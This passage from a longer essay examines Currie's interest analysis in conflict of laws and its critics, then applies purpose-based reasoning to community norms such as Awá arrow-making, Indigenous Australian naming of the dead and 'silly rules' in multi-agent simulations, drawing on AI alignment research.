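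## Whether a rule's reach can be read from its purpose

The New York judges could attribute two purposes to Ontario's guest statute because its words did not settle whom it covered. Most statutes leave this open. Legislatures tend to write "any person" with local cases in mind, and courts decline to take the words literally. Vázquez and Bogue give the example of a federal statute on injuries to "any seaman". In *Lauritzen v. Larsen* (1953), Justice Jackson observed that a literal reading would cover a sailor on a Chinese boat that never left China's waters. Somebody therefore has to supply a limit. In Carroll's case McClellan took it from the place-of-event rule. Currie took it from the rule's purpose, by an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

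1. A judge can identify the purpose of each rule.
2. The purpose shows whom the rule serves.
3. A state makes its rules to serve its own people.
4. The rule therefore reaches a case if applying it there would serve the state's own people, and not otherwise.

Rules of conduct need a broader third premise, since a speed limit serves everyone on the state's roads. Currie thought the purpose of the Massachusetts rule on wives' contracts was to protect married women. He then asked which married women, and answered, "those with whose welfare Massachusetts is concerned, of course". On this reading, the rule releases a Massachusetts wife from her contract wherever she signs it, but never releases a wife from Maine.

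### Whether a judge can identify the purpose

Vázquez and Bogue begin their attack with Currie's own example. They agree with feminist critics that laws against wives' contracts probably served to subordinate wives to their husbands rather than protect them. Currie could reply that the rule then serves Massachusetts husbands, and keep most of his analysis. Even that reply needs some care in the Pratts' case, because Daniel Pratt wanted the guaranty and could not get credit without it.

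They also object that a statute is usually a compromise. Suppose some Massachusetts legislators had wanted to void wives' contracts and fine anyone who tried to make one. Others thought this interfered too much with freedom of contract, so the legislature voided the contracts without imposing a fine. Currie knew that the legislature had weighed the security of commerce as well as the protection of wives, but he took the policy that prevailed as the purpose of the law. In this example it is hard to tell which policy prevailed, because either side could claim to have won.

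The purpose a judge finds in a law depends on the law she compares it with. Compared with Maine's law, Massachusetts law clearly favours wives. If New Hampshire imposed the fine, Massachusetts law would, compared with New Hampshire's, favour people who want to do business with wives. Judges who interpret a statute in a local case have no second law to compare it with, so Vázquez and Bogue conclude that Currie's method is not the ordinary interpretation he claimed it was.

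That conclusion seems right, but it undermines Currie's description of the method more than the method itself. A choice-of-law case always involves two laws, and the judge needs to know what depends on the difference between them. A Boston merchant who gives credit to a New Hampshire wife benefits from Massachusetts's decision not to fine him, so Massachusetts has an interest in his case. If he gives credit to a Maine wife, Massachusetts law can only cost him the debt, and Massachusetts has no interest in imposing that loss. The two results are consistent because they depend on different features of the same law.

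### Whether rules serve only a state's own people

Vázquez and Bogue object that Currie treated every law as the outcome of a contest between local interest groups, when a legislature may adopt a rule because it thinks the rule is just. Such a legislature may want courts to apply the rule to everybody. If it limits the rule's reach, it will do so because it hesitates to impose its values on another society or wants to avoid friction with other states, not because outsiders fall outside the rule's purpose. Vázquez and Bogue therefore doubt that interest analysis can reliably identify even false conflicts.

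According to Iowa's courts, one purpose of the state's guest statute was to prevent ingratitude by guests. In *Pfau*, Justice Proctor treated this as a concern for Iowa hosts. But people who think it shameful to sue a friend who gave them a lift presumably think so whether the friend comes from Iowa or New Jersey. If Iowa's legislators were acting on that view, barring Pfau's claim would have served their purpose, and Iowa did have an interest in the case.

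Still, believing that a rule is just for everyone is different from claiming the authority to apply it to everyone. Legislators think murder is wrong everywhere, but they leave most foreign murders to foreign courts. So even a rule of justice has some limit. Currie's argument can't supply that limit, because he infers a rule's reach from whom it benefits.

In 1981 John Hart Ely asked whether a state should favour its own people. The Constitution entitles the citizens of each state to the "privileges and immunities" of citizens in the others. Broadly, a state may not deny visitors important rights that it gives its residents unless it has a good reason other than where they live. Roosevelt cites Ely and Douglas Laycock when he argues that this clause defeats Currie's idea that a state's interest centres on its own residents. Laycock wrote that a state's interest in enriching local citizens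 "simply should not count".

Laycock's example involves two friends, Del from Delaware, which has a guest statute, and Mary from Maryland, which does not. They have two accidents, with Mary driving in one and Del in the other, and Roosevelt adds that the accidents are identical and happen in the same state. Del sues Mary in Delaware, and she counterclaims. If Delaware's statute exists only to protect Delaware hosts, it bars Mary's claim against Del but not Del's claim against Mary. (Currie's default would bar Del's claim too, because neither state has an interest in it and the court would fall back on Delaware law.)

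Currie knew of the problem but denied that his method had created it. He thought the old system had "obscured and suppressed" a discrimination that was always there. This is an unconvincing reply to Laycock's example, since the place-of-event rule would treat Del and Mary alike. Kramer offers a better defence. When Arizona's judges decline to apply Arizona law between two Californians, they may be deferring to California, and Kramer thinks such deference reduces the friction between states that the clause was meant to prevent. Roosevelt replies that the clause gives rights to individuals, and that the Supreme Court has never suggested that a state may waive its citizens' rights elsewhere. Even if Kramer is right, his defence covers only cases like *Babcock*, in which the parties share a home, and Del and Mary have no common home to which Delaware could defer.

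### From local cases to mixed ones

Vázquez and Bogue argue that even a judge who correctly identifies a rule's purpose as protecting Massachusetts wives can't conclude that it covers all their contracts. The legislature put wives' interests above creditors' for cases in which everyone came from Massachusetts. Creditors there may have had little choice but to deal with their neighbours, whereas a merchant in Maine could sell to New Hampshire instead. If Massachusetts wives could escape their promises to outsiders, outsiders might hesitate to give credit to anyone in Massachusetts, and other states might retaliate. A legislature that had considered this might have protected wives only against local creditors, or only when they signed in Massachusetts.

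Vázquez and Bogue think this would not have changed Currie's answer in *Milliken*, because they describe Mrs Pratt as a Maine woman who dealt with a Massachusetts creditor. Gray's opinion places her in Massachusetts and the creditors in Maine, so their point applies directly to her case. If the rule protected Massachusetts wives only against local creditors, Massachusetts had no interest in releasing Mrs Pratt from a debt to merchants in Portland. Only Maine would then have had an interest, so the conflict would have been false.

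Currie had wondered whether Massachusetts was concerned enough about its wives to push the policy that far, and whether the policy should perhaps apply only when both parties were local. But he did not think courts should judge how strongly a legislature felt about its own policy, so he left the question out of his method. Vázquez and Bogue reply that a judge who ignores considerations the legislature would surely have weighed can't claim to reach the legislature's answer. They add that when Currie proposed his method, the old rule had a better claim to reflect legislative intent, because legislatures had passed their statutes when everyone expected courts to apply that rule. Baxter's test does take friction into account, but it relies on the same way of finding purposes as Currie's.

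Lea Brilmayer had made a similar charge in articles of 1980 and 1985, arguing that judges who use the method construct the legislature's intent rather than discover it. Kay (1997), who had studied under Currie and taught Brilmayer, quotes her in *The Entrails of a Goat* as calling interest analysis a "house without foundations" built on the "myth" of legislative intent. Brilmayer thought that announcing a state's interest after studying a statute's policy was no more trustworthy than announcing that the gods want a human sacrifice after inspecting a goat's insides.

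Roosevelt restates the charge as a dilemma. If interests are objective, a scholar can deduce them by reasoning about what a state ought to want, but they are then as fictional as Beale's vested rights, and judges may ignore them. If interests are subjective, they depend on what each state actually decides, and a scholar has no basis for telling a state that it has misjudged its own interests. Roosevelt accepts the subjective reading and concedes that it leaves the method without authority to correct anyone. He still thinks the method is useful, because it makes judges ask what states are trying to do.

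Kay thinks Brilmayer overstates her case, and uses *Pfau* to reply. In that case, Proctor took the purposes of Iowa's guest statute from Iowa's own courts and only checked whether applying the statute to the parties would achieve any of those purposes. An interest in this sense follows from comparing a known policy with the facts, and doesn't require the legislature to have thought about travellers from New Jersey.

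This is a good reply where a state's courts have stated the rule's purpose, but they have not always done so. Kay notes that in *Reich* Traynor cited no Missouri cases and relied on the general purpose of damages caps. Even in *Pfau*, Proctor wrote that Iowa's aims "would ordinarily apply to Iowa domiciliaries", which looks like his own inference. Brilmayer's objection therefore still applies to the step from a rule's purpose to whom the rule is meant to benefit.

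Kay and Brilmayer also disagree about whether a judge may ignore the other state's choice-of-law rules, as Proctor ignored Connecticut's. If Connecticut's courts consistently apply the law of the place of the accident, that seems to be the best available evidence of how far they think Connecticut law reaches. Roosevelt defends Currie on this point. He argues that a choice-of-law rule can't create a right that a statute withholds. If a Connecticut statute covers only people injured in Connecticut, a rule that selects Connecticut law for an accident elsewhere does not help the victim. The rule also can't take away a right that the statute grants. Even the territorialists accepted that when two people from one state had an accident in a place without any law, their home state's law applied. Roosevelt concludes that these rules determine which of two rights prevails, not whether the rights exist.

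His argument works for Connecticut, but not for every court. In Carroll's case, McClellan used the place-of-event rule to decide how far Alabama's statute reached. If a state's highest court interprets its own law that way, a judge elsewhere can hardly claim to know better what the state intended.

Weinberg's history of the Supreme Court's decisions suggests another reply to Brilmayer. Under *Allstate*, a state may apply its law only if its contacts with the case give it some interest, so judges need the concept even if scholars reject it. But this constitutional test sets only a minimum for applying a state's law and doesn't show whether its lawmakers would have wanted it applied.

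### Reach first, then priority

Roosevelt thinks the phrase "choice of law" conceals two questions. A court should first ask how far each law reaches, meaning whether the plaintiff's law gives the plaintiff a right and whether the defendant's law gives the defendant a defence. If both do, the rights conflict and the court needs a rule of priority. Courts already treat state and federal law this way, since both can apply to one lawsuit and federal law prevails where they clash. In Roosevelt's view, Beale had only rules about reach, which he designed so that conflicts never arose. Currie had better rules about reach but only one rule of priority, the preference for forum law, which he described as merely the best available.

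Roosevelt then uses the Constitution to extend the reach of each rule. A state that would give its own resident a right must normally give an outsider the same right in the same situation. Many of Currie's unprovided-for cases and false conflicts therefore become true conflicts.

Roosevelt relies on equal treatment, so he doesn't need Oregon's legislators to have had wives from other states in mind. In *Erwin*, Oregon would let an Oregon wife sue Thomas, so it must let Mrs Erwin sue him. Washington would protect a Washington driver from such a claim, so it must protect Thomas. Both rules apply, and the Oregon court has to rank them. It could adopt a general rule that the law of the place of the accident prevails in injury cases, in which case Mrs Erwin would lose.

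False conflicts change in the same way. In *Grant v. McAuliffe* (1953), Californians collided in Arizona, where a claim ended with the wrongdoer's death. Currie thought Arizona had no conceivable interest in applying this rule, because there was no Arizona estate to protect. Roosevelt argues that since Arizona would let an Arizonan's estate use the defence, it must generally let a Californian's estate use it too. He admits that this is odd for a rule that hardly affects how people drive, and accepts that Arizona could perhaps leave such matters to the law of the parties' common home. He is more confident about rules of conduct, and thinks it would be intolerable if a Californian who obeyed Arizona's speed limit could not rely on that because the person he hit was also Californian.

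The Constitution also restricts the rules of priority, because a state may not prefer its own law simply for being its own, as Currie's preference for forum law does. Roosevelt imagines Al from Alabama, who collides with George in Alabama and with Lou from Louisiana in Louisiana. Al would like Alabama law to govern both cases. But the cases are mirror images, so every reason for applying Alabama law to the first is a reason for applying Louisiana law to the second. Alabama's judges may choose their reasons, but they have to accept those reasons even when they favour another state's law.

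This scheme no longer treats false conflicts as easy cases, although most scholars consider the false conflict Currie's best discovery. In exchange, a judge who guesses a rule's purpose wrongly no longer excludes that rule before comparing it with the other. Roosevelt predicts that states will usually agree on priority once they stop favouring themselves. The ranking also needs reasons, and anyone who applies the law of the common home to immunities and the law of the place to speed limits is still relying on the purposes of such rules, but for whole categories instead of single statutes.

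Vázquez and Bogue doubt that deciding which laws reach a case is as separate from ranking those laws as Roosevelt suggests. If the forum's law reaches a case, the forum's judges need authority to apply another state's law instead. Vázquez and Bogue think that authority must come from an implied permission in the forum's law, so ranking the laws also involves interpreting them.

### Where American law stands

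Currie asked judges to interpret statutes by imagining what the legislature would have decided, but few American judges now do so. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the United States Supreme Court refused to guess what Congress would have wanted. It presumes that a federal statute does not apply abroad without a clear indication that it does. Vázquez and Bogue report that Austin Peters, who used software to code over 44,000 state court opinions, found that the use of textual methods had also risen rapidly in state supreme courts since 1980.

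Even so, the Supreme Court has found it hard to avoid considering purposes. Under *Morrison*, whether a statute applies to a partly foreign case depends on whether the statute's "focus" lies in the United States, and later opinions have described the focus as the statute's purpose. In *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023), a trademark case, Justice Sotomayor thought the purpose was to protect consumers from confusion, so she would have asked whether confusion was likely to occur in the United States. The majority required relevant conduct there, regardless of what the statute was meant to protect.

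Many state courts still use methods in choice of law that they have dropped in other areas. Vázquez and Bogue, citing an annual survey of American decisions for 2022, report that well over half of the states use interest analysis, the Second Restatement or a combination of the two for injury and contract cases. About half have adopted the Second Restatement. California is one of the last to use pure interest analysis, at least for injuries. In 2004 George also counted New Jersey among the pure interest analysis states, but it later used the Second Restatement's test to settle true conflicts.

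At least 22 states presume that their own statutes do not apply outside their borders, while at least 17 have declined to do so. The presumption and interest analysis can coexist in one case. In *Bernhard*, the California court accepted that the state's criminal statute on serving drunken customers did not apply in Nevada, then used interest analysis to extend California's judge-made negligence law to the casino. Washington has no such presumption, and its judges applied the state's age-discrimination statute to a California resident in *Burnside v. Simpson Paper Co.* (1994). They reasoned that Washington employers could otherwise discriminate freely against outsiders, which would undermine the aim of deterring discrimination. They quoted Currie extensively but found that the statute's purpose extended to nonresidents.

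The American Law Institute's draft Third Restatement, whose Reporter is Roosevelt, adopts his two steps. If a state's legislature or courts have limited the reach of its law, courts elsewhere must respect the limit. Otherwise its presumption of broad reach turns most disputes between differing laws into true conflicts, and fixed rules settle priority. For injuries, Vázquez and Bogue describe rules that first separate issues about conduct from issues about persons, much as New York's judges did in *Schultz*. Four main rules follow:

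- If the conduct and the injury occur in one state, its law governs issues about conduct.
- If the parties share a home, its law governs issues about persons.
- If their home laws conflict and the conduct and injury occur in one state, that state's law governs issues about persons too.
- If the conduct occurs in one state and the injury in another, the law of the state of conduct governs both, with some exceptions.

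The table applies these rules to earlier cases. It assumes that guest statutes concern persons, and it leaves the exceptions aside.

| Case | Law the court applied | Law under the draft's rules |
|---|---|---|
| *Babcock* | New York | New York, the parties' home |
| *Schultz* | New Jersey | New Jersey, if the defendants count as based there |
| *Neumeier* | Ontario | Ontario, where the accident happened |
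| *Hurtado* | California | California, where the accident happened |
| *Erwin* | Oregon | Washington, where the accident happened |
| *Bernhard* | California | Nevada, where the casino served the drinks |

In the two cases where the results differ, the judges applied their own state's law. The draft also leads to the result in *Babcock* without requiring judges to decide whether Ontario had an interest. According to its commentary, the common-home rule holds even if another state has a contrary policy. Judges may depart from the rules when exceptional circumstances make another law "manifestly more appropriate", but the draft makes this standard hard to meet.

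ALI's *Restatement of the Law Third, Conflict of Laws* is unfinished. According to its project page, members approved the sections on the two steps in 2022 and the material on injuries in 2023, when they also voted to amend the section separating conduct from persons. In 2025 they approved Tentative Draft No. 5, which covers procedure and marriage. An approved draft represents the Institute's position, and lawyers may cite it until the official text appears. No court has to follow it, so its effect depends on how many states adopt it. Vázquez and Bogue expect that wide adoption would hasten the decline of Currie's method.

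### What survives if purposes are only plausible readings

Vázquez and Bogue think their criticism leaves states free to use interest analysis but removes one argument for it, that judges who use it are carrying out the legislature's wishes. A court that keeps the method has to defend it on other grounds, such as how well it avoids friction with other states and how predictable its results are. Vázquez and Bogue note that any alternative, including a fixed presumption, is also a policy that judges have made and must justify.

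A more modest version of Fuld's reasoning in *Babcock* is defensible. A judge can list the purposes that fit the statute's words and the available evidence, without deciding what Ontario's legislators had in mind, and then ask whether applying New York law would set back any of them. Of the five possible purposes considered earlier, only the least plausible gave Ontario an interest, so the conclusion that the conflict was false doesn't depend on which of the other four is correct.

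This version finds fewer false conflicts, because a single serious reading that gives the other state an interest is enough to rule one out. It also has trouble ruling out an interest when a rule rests on a principle of justice, since a legislature can care about the principle even if nobody in its state loses anything. The rule itself sometimes provides evidence of whether the legislature sees it that way. If people may contract out of the rule, the legislature probably doesn't regard it as something justice demands of everyone.

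How closely a judge should examine purposes also depends on the harm a mistake would do. A judge who wrongly finds a false conflict overrides another state's policy without weighing it, and writes in her opinion that there was nothing to weigh. Wrongly finding a true conflict creates some unnecessary work and may lead her to apply a law that serves no purpose in the case. The draft Third Restatement accepts more of these unnecessary conflicts, which is tolerable when fixed rules can settle them quickly. Where there are no agreed rules of priority, each extra conflict is harder to resolve, so the case for looking carefully at purposes is stronger.

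If a judge misreads the policy behind a statute, the legislature can amend the statute or state where it applies. Members of a congregation or a hiking club have no legislature to correct a misreading of their norms, so they can only object.

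## Purposes of community norms that nobody enacted

When members of a congregation object to how someone has applied their norm, they show whom and what they think it covers. This is a first step toward finding the norm's purpose, even though no legislature gave it one. The idea that a rule's purpose determines its scope is much older than Currie, and its early advocates did not confine it to statutes. Vázquez and Bogue quote Guy de Coquille, a sixteenth-century French jurist who wanted to classify laws by "the presumed and apparent purpose of those who have enacted the statute or custom", though he assumed that someone had enacted the custom.

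Nobody enacted the congregation's norm about photographs, but it survives only because people keep enforcing it, and they presumably have reasons. Its purpose is in one respect easier to find than a statute's, because the congregation's members are still there to ask, whereas New York's judges had to guess what Ontario's legislators had meant. For Currie's method, the purpose of a community norm is what the people who uphold it are trying to achieve, and for whom.

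Some norms may have no purpose in this sense. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* suggests that much enforcement happens simply because familiar behaviour makes people feel good and unfamiliar behaviour makes them feel bad, and they treat the other person accordingly. A hiker who scowls at a stranger's odd hat may not be protecting anything. Disapproval is also hard to interpret, because groups usually punish a breach with silence, avoidance or exclusion, which doesn't tell the offender which rule he broke, let alone its purpose (Wynn, Satija and colleagues 2026, *Reading the Room*).

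### Members, outsiders and the group's benefit

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) uses an example from an ethnography of the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow over a grill, and keep finished arrows warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine, and they shot most of their game with shotguns. The others mock one man who makes much longer arrows with bright feathers, and he is the only man who does not socialise with the rest of the village.

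The Awá associate bright feathers with the world of spirits and ancestors, and fire and cooking with masculinity and divinity. The ethnographers concluded that many of the arrow-making practices have no practical function. They also saw the odd arrows as a sign that their maker was losing his "Awá-ness", which suggests that the practice helps the group by marking who belongs to it.

The norm covers different people under each of these accounts. Suppose a hunter from another people visits with red feathers on his arrows. If bright feathers belong with the spirits, his arrows may trouble the Awá as much as their neighbour's do. If dark feathers mark an Awá man, the visitor's arrows don't matter, because nobody takes him for one. If the practice has no function and therefore no purpose, the norm never applies to anyone, which can't be right, since the village plainly enforces it.

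An outsider can see a norm's purpose when the community's members can't. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2020) describes Latin American groups whose cooks add a handful of ash to the pot when they prepare maize. The cooks generally can't explain this except as tradition, but ash helps the body absorb niacin, which helps prevent pellagra, a disease that can be fatal. This function suggests that the practice matters to anyone who lives largely on maize, though someone who relied only on the cooks' explanation might take it for local manners. A newcomer who opens a canteen and cooks without ash might harm its regular customers, while a visitor who cooks one meal without it harms nobody.

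A norm's purpose can also come from imagining what people would have agreed to. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) describes how a rule can be the stored result of an imagined bargain. A sign that reads "emergency vehicles only" might no longer apply once the emergency is over, and reconstructing the bargain shows why. This method is useful for norms that a community has never discussed. But it shares a weakness with Currie's imagined legislature, because whoever imagines the bargain also decides what people would have agreed to.

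### Six kinds of norm

Once a norm has a plausible purpose, its reach depends mostly on whom that purpose concerns.

| What the norm does | Example | When the group has an interest |
|---|---|---|
| Protects members | A congregation asks before sharing someone's photograph | A member is in the picture, whoever took it |
| Protects strangers | Villagers feed any traveller who arrives | A traveller is in the village |
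| Orders a shared place | Neighbours keep quiet on Sunday morning | Someone there can hear the noise, whoever makes it |
| Coordinates | Walkers keep left on a narrow path | People with different habits meet on the path |
| Marks membership | Awá men use dark feathers | A member, or someone who could pass for one, makes the arrows |
| Binds everyone, in its members' view | Vegetarians condemn killing animals for food | Anyone kills an animal for food, anywhere |

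In the hiking club example, the congregation has an interest in the album's pictures that show the friend's face, but not in those of the hills or of club members from outside the congregation. The conflict is therefore false for most of the album. The congregation's claim depends on who is in the picture, so it would be the same if a stranger had taken it.

Hospitality doesn't fit Currie's assumption that a community makes its rules for its own people. Suppose a villager offers lunch to a visiting surveyor, whose colleagues expect one another to refuse anything from a client so that nobody suspects a bribe. The village's norm is meant for outsiders like the surveyor, but Currie's assumption would exclude him from it. If the villager is a client, both groups have an interest in seeing their norm followed, so the conflict is true. If he only owns a field that the surveyor is crossing, nobody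 can suspect a bribe, and the surveyor can eat the lunch without going against his colleagues' norm.

A norm that orders a shared place works like a speed limit: it protects the people who are there. A family that rents a house on a quiet street may come from a village where everyone mows at seven on Sunday morning. The village gains nothing if the family mows that early on the new street, and the neighbours lose sleep. If all the neighbours are away, the noise disturbs nobody, so the street's norm has no purpose at stake either.

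Norms that coordinate behavior can differ with little conflict between their purposes, much as states may require different formalities for making a will but have the same aim. When walkers who keep left meet walkers who keep right, both groups want to avoid a collision, and neither needs its own habit to prevail. Any shared rule will do, and the larger group's habit is usually the easiest to adopt because fewer people have to change.

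An outsider who follows a membership norm can do more damage than one who ignores it. If a club gives a badge to people who have walked a certain route, a stranger who doesn't wear the badge does no harm, but one who wears it without having walked the route makes it a less reliable sign of who has.

The vegetarians' norm seems to conflict with other groups' norms at every meal that includes meat. Whom the members rebuke can help show whether it does. If they reproach one another for eating meat but say nothing to strangers in a restaurant, they believe that eating meat is wrong everywhere but don't claim authority over everyone, much as legislators believe that murder abroad is wrong without claiming authority over it.

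### Names and pictures of the dead

In many parts of Indigenous Australia, people restrict the use of a dead person's name and photograph during a period of mourning. According to *Indigenous cultural protocols*, by the public broadcaster SBS, the community decides how long the period lasts, and people may refer to the dead person by a description, such as "the old man who painted". Services Australia, the government's social security agency, describes strict rules about such names in both Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander cultures and says that conventions vary from place to place. Its guidance, *Indigenous naming conventions*, adds that a living person may use another name until allowed to use their own again, presumably because the dead person had the same name.

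The restriction has exceptions. SBS tells journalists to get written permission from the family or community, and to avoid using the name at first when asking for that permission. Media Diversity Australia's *Reporting on Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Peoples and Issues* (2020) tells reporters to check that family or clan representatives have given permission for the particular use, and to put a warning at the start of the story after discussing its wording.

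This guidance links the restriction to mourning, and the norm could have at least two purposes. It may spare mourners from encountering the dead person's name or face, or it may express something owed to the dead person, whoever is listening. The use of warnings favours the first purpose, because a warning lets a mourner turn away but would do little good if printing the name were itself the wrong. The *Gulanga Good Practice Guide* from ACTCOSS, a council of social service organisations in Canberra, suggests warning Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander readers that a publication may contain the names, voices or images of people who have died. The Australia Council for the Arts prints names of the dead in its own protocol guide under a similar warning.

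Other evidence is less clear. The University of Queensland's *Passing of an Elder or Valued Person* lists avoiding the dead person's given names among the protocols everyone must follow. That could mean members think the duty binds everyone, or only that a mourner may hear the name from anybody. ACTCOSS cautions that a warning is not always practical or appropriate. All these organisations are advising outsiders such as journalists and officials, and reasons may differ between communities.

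Suppose a museum in Norway credits every artist by full name, and a painter whose community temporarily restricts naming the dead died last month. If the norm is meant to spare mourners and the museum records his name in an inventory that only its staff read, the conflict is false. If the museum puts the name on its website, where his family may see it, both communities have an interest. The museum can still reduce the conflict by using a description for now and asking the family when it may restore the credit. But if the norm expresses a duty to the dead, even the inventory entry matters. The curator can't determine the norm's purpose by reasoning about it from Norway, and the guidance already directs her to the people who can.

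### Local and universal norms

The psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues studied whether people distinguish local norms from universal ones. They asked children whether hitting another child, or breaking a school rule on something like dress, would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, or in a school with no rule against it. Even young children tended to say that hitting would still be wrong but the clothes would be fine. Turiel called the first kind of norm moral and the second conventional, and connected moral norms with harm, justice and rights. If everyone drew the line there, an outsider could work out whom a norm covers from its content, because harm norms would apply to everyone and other norms only within their own community.

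People can believe that a norm binds everyone even when breaking it hurts nobody. In *Affect, Culture, and Morality* (1993), Haidt, Koller and Dias told 360 adults and children in Brazil and the United States stories about offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with a flag. Students at elite universities treated these acts as matters of convention or taste, but most other participants, especially in Brazil, treated them as moral wrongs.

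*Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (Kelly, Stich and colleagues, 2007) describes an online survey that tested whether adults condemn harm regardless of time and authority. One question concerned a ship's officer who whips a sailor for being drunk on duty. Respondents accepted the whipping far more often if it happened three hundred years ago, when the practice was common, than if it happened in modern times. Some of them may have been excusing the officer rather than approving of whipping, so the result does not prove that they regard the norm against it as local. *Moral Parochialism and Contextual Contingency Across Seven Societies* (Fessler and colleagues, 2015) reports substantial evidence from five small-scale and two large-scale societies that adults judge harmful acts less severely when the acts are distant in time or place, or when an authority approves of them.

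An outsider therefore can't safely infer a norm's reach from whether breaking it causes harm. It is better to ask members Turiel's questions about the norm. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* summarises the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's distinction between social and moral norms, which suggests another question. She holds that people follow social norms on condition that others who matter to them follow or approve of those norms, but often regard moral norms as unconditional. One could ask a member of the congregation whether she would still seek permission for photographs if nobody else there did. Her answer would show how much she thinks the norm depends on the group, though her motives may well be mixed.

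### Silly rules

Some norms seem to serve no purpose that talking with members would reveal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule silly if one person's compliance gives nobody else a direct material benefit. Examples include dress codes and the Awá's rules about feathers. They stress that such rules are not silly to the people who follow them, and argue that a group can benefit from having them.

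Their argument rests on simulated groups of 100 agents. In each interaction, one agent is the potential victim of a rule-breaker and another is a bystander, who either always punishes breaches or never does. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the bystander punishes breaches and loses 1 if he does not, so belonging to the group benefits an agent only if more than half of the members punish. Under a silly rule, the victim has nothing at stake but still learns whether the bystander is a punisher. Agents can leave when they expect to lose more from membership than they gain.

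The researchers then made the agents very unsure how many punishers there were, although the true share was a favourable 60 per cent. When nine in ten interactions involved silly rules, about three quarters of the groups lasted 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. When only 40 per cent were punishers, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members. These results required enforcement to be only a small burden. If members were already confident about one another, silly rules were just a burden, and groups with many of them shrank and collapsed more often.

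Köster and colleagues found a related benefit among artificial agents that learn by trial and error. The agents collect berries for points. One kind of berry is poisonous, but it takes effect only 100 steps later, so an agent can hardly tell which berry caused the harm. In some groups, eating the poisonous berry marks an agent in a colour that others can see, and anyone who punishes a marked agent earns points. In other groups, eating one particular harmless berry also marks the agent. The groups with this pointless taboo learned to punish and comply faster and more stably, and did better in the middle stages of learning. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* concludes that pointless rules can help agents learn to enforce and comply with norms in general.

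Neither experiment shows that human groups keep their dress codes for this reason. Both simulations had the rules built in, so they tested what silly rules do, not where they come from. But the idea is plausible enough to be a problem for Currie's method. A judge who looked only at what a silly rule requires would find nobody it protects, conclude that the group has no interest, and set the rule aside in every clash. If the models are right, the group benefits from enforcing the rule, whatever it requires. The group then has a small interest when members can see a breach and almost none when they can't. Many clashes that look like false conflicts from the content of the norms would be true conflicts, with little at stake for one side.

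An occasional outsider probably does little damage. In the 2018 simulation, the rule-breakers come from outside the group, and members learn from the bystander's reaction. If everybody knows that tourists are exempt from a dress code, nobody takes a tourist's bare head as a sign that enforcement has broken down. A large number of exempt outsiders might do more damage, because members would have fewer occasions to see one another enforce rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise this possibility for large numbers of self-driving cars among human drivers, but leave it open.

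They also think that when following every rule is too burdensome, an AI system should prioritize the important ones and compromise on the silly ones. This is close to comparative impairment, and it is sensible if one can tell the two kinds apart. The ash in the maize pot shows how even a cautious outsider could mistake an important norm for a silly one, since the cooks would explain it only as tradition. Because such a mistake could kill people, an unexplained norm about food, water or illness deserves more deference than one about clothing.

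### Legal technique and clashes of culture

Members may also disagree about what their own norm means. In *From Multiculturalism to Technique*, Knop, Michaels and Riles (2012) address such disagreements by applying conflict-of-laws methods to disputes usually described as cultural. They think feminist debate about practices such as veiling and polygamy has stalled over whether equality or culture should prevail in general. They chose a mundane example, based on a real lawsuit in California. Toru, the head of a Japanese family company, transfers shares to his daughter Yoshiko, who lives and works in California, in a document that calls the transfer a gift. For a long time she votes the shares as he wishes, and his formal authority to vote them for her expires. When they fall out, he says that he gave her the shares "in name only" and still controls them.

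In Japan, heads of family companies commonly put shares in a chosen successor's name to avoid disputes after their death, and courts there have often held that the named holder has no control. California gift law requires the giver to give up control completely. Toru therefore argues that his gift failed under California law, while Yoshiko relies on Japanese law, which has no such requirement.

Knop and colleagues ask whom each rule protects. California's requirement protects givers from being tricked, but this giver lives in Japan. Japan's more relaxed rule arguably protects recipients, but this recipient lives in California. Since neither state has an interest in applying its rule, Knop and colleagues treat the conflict as having disappeared, though they note that lawyers technically call this an unprovided-for case. The court still doesn't know who controls the company. As in Mrs Erwin's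 case, each party prefers the law of the other's home.

They call the claim that California's rule protects only givers an "as if" assertion, which is not necessarily true or false and cannot be refuted. The result also depends on how the court classifies the dispute. Under California company law, voting rights ordinarily go with ownership, and a restriction on selling shares must appear on them so that it does not mislead third parties. Japanese courts usually try to carry out the intention of a family company's head. If the court treats the case as a matter of company law, Japan seems to have an interest in Toru's succession plan and California in protecting people who deal with the holder of the shares, so there may well be a true conflict.

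Other parts of their approach depend less on guessing purposes. A court can divide a dispute into issues and choose a law for each, which lawyers call *dépeçage*. It might use Japanese law to decide whether control can be separate from ownership, and its own procedural law to decide whether Toru's private understanding counts as evidence. The Norwegian museum could similarly follow the community's norm for the website and its own for the inventory. A court can also focus on the particular case. Toru says he meant to strengthen Yoshiko's position against her brother, and she also regards the gift as a source of power. The court doesn't have to decide whether gifts within families generally exploit women, because both parties agree that this one was meant to help her.

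Knop and colleagues also describe a German doctrine called acting under the wrong law, which lets a court consider that people arranged their affairs with another country's law in mind, even though that law does not govern. Community norms need a similar doctrine. A newcomer who follows the manners of her old neighbourhood may break a norm of the new one, but she has not shown the contempt that the same act would express in someone who grew up there.

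Members of a community may disagree about a norm's purpose. According to the paper, a court that asks three experts about Japanese law on name-only gifts will probably get three answers. Yoshiko could try to show that the practice belongs to a system that favours eldest sons, and Toru could reply that the survival of the family business is what really counts. The judge must adopt the account she thinks most accurate, even if she finds another more progressive. Anyone who asks about a community norm faces the same problem without expert witnesses, and someone who consults only the head of the household will hear Toru's version.

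The paper accepts that critics have good reasons to distrust legal technique. It can make a political choice look like a technical one, judges can bend it to reach the result they want, and conflict of laws arguably helped uphold slavery and further Nazi laws. The paper replies that specialists learn these criticisms along with the technique and use it knowing its limits. This awareness gives some protection in a courtroom, where Toru can call his own experts on Japanese law and the judge has to give reasons. Members of a congregation have no such opportunity when an outsider makes an "as if" assumption about their norm, and they may first hear of it when the photograph is already in the album.

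## How an AI system could sort clashes between norms

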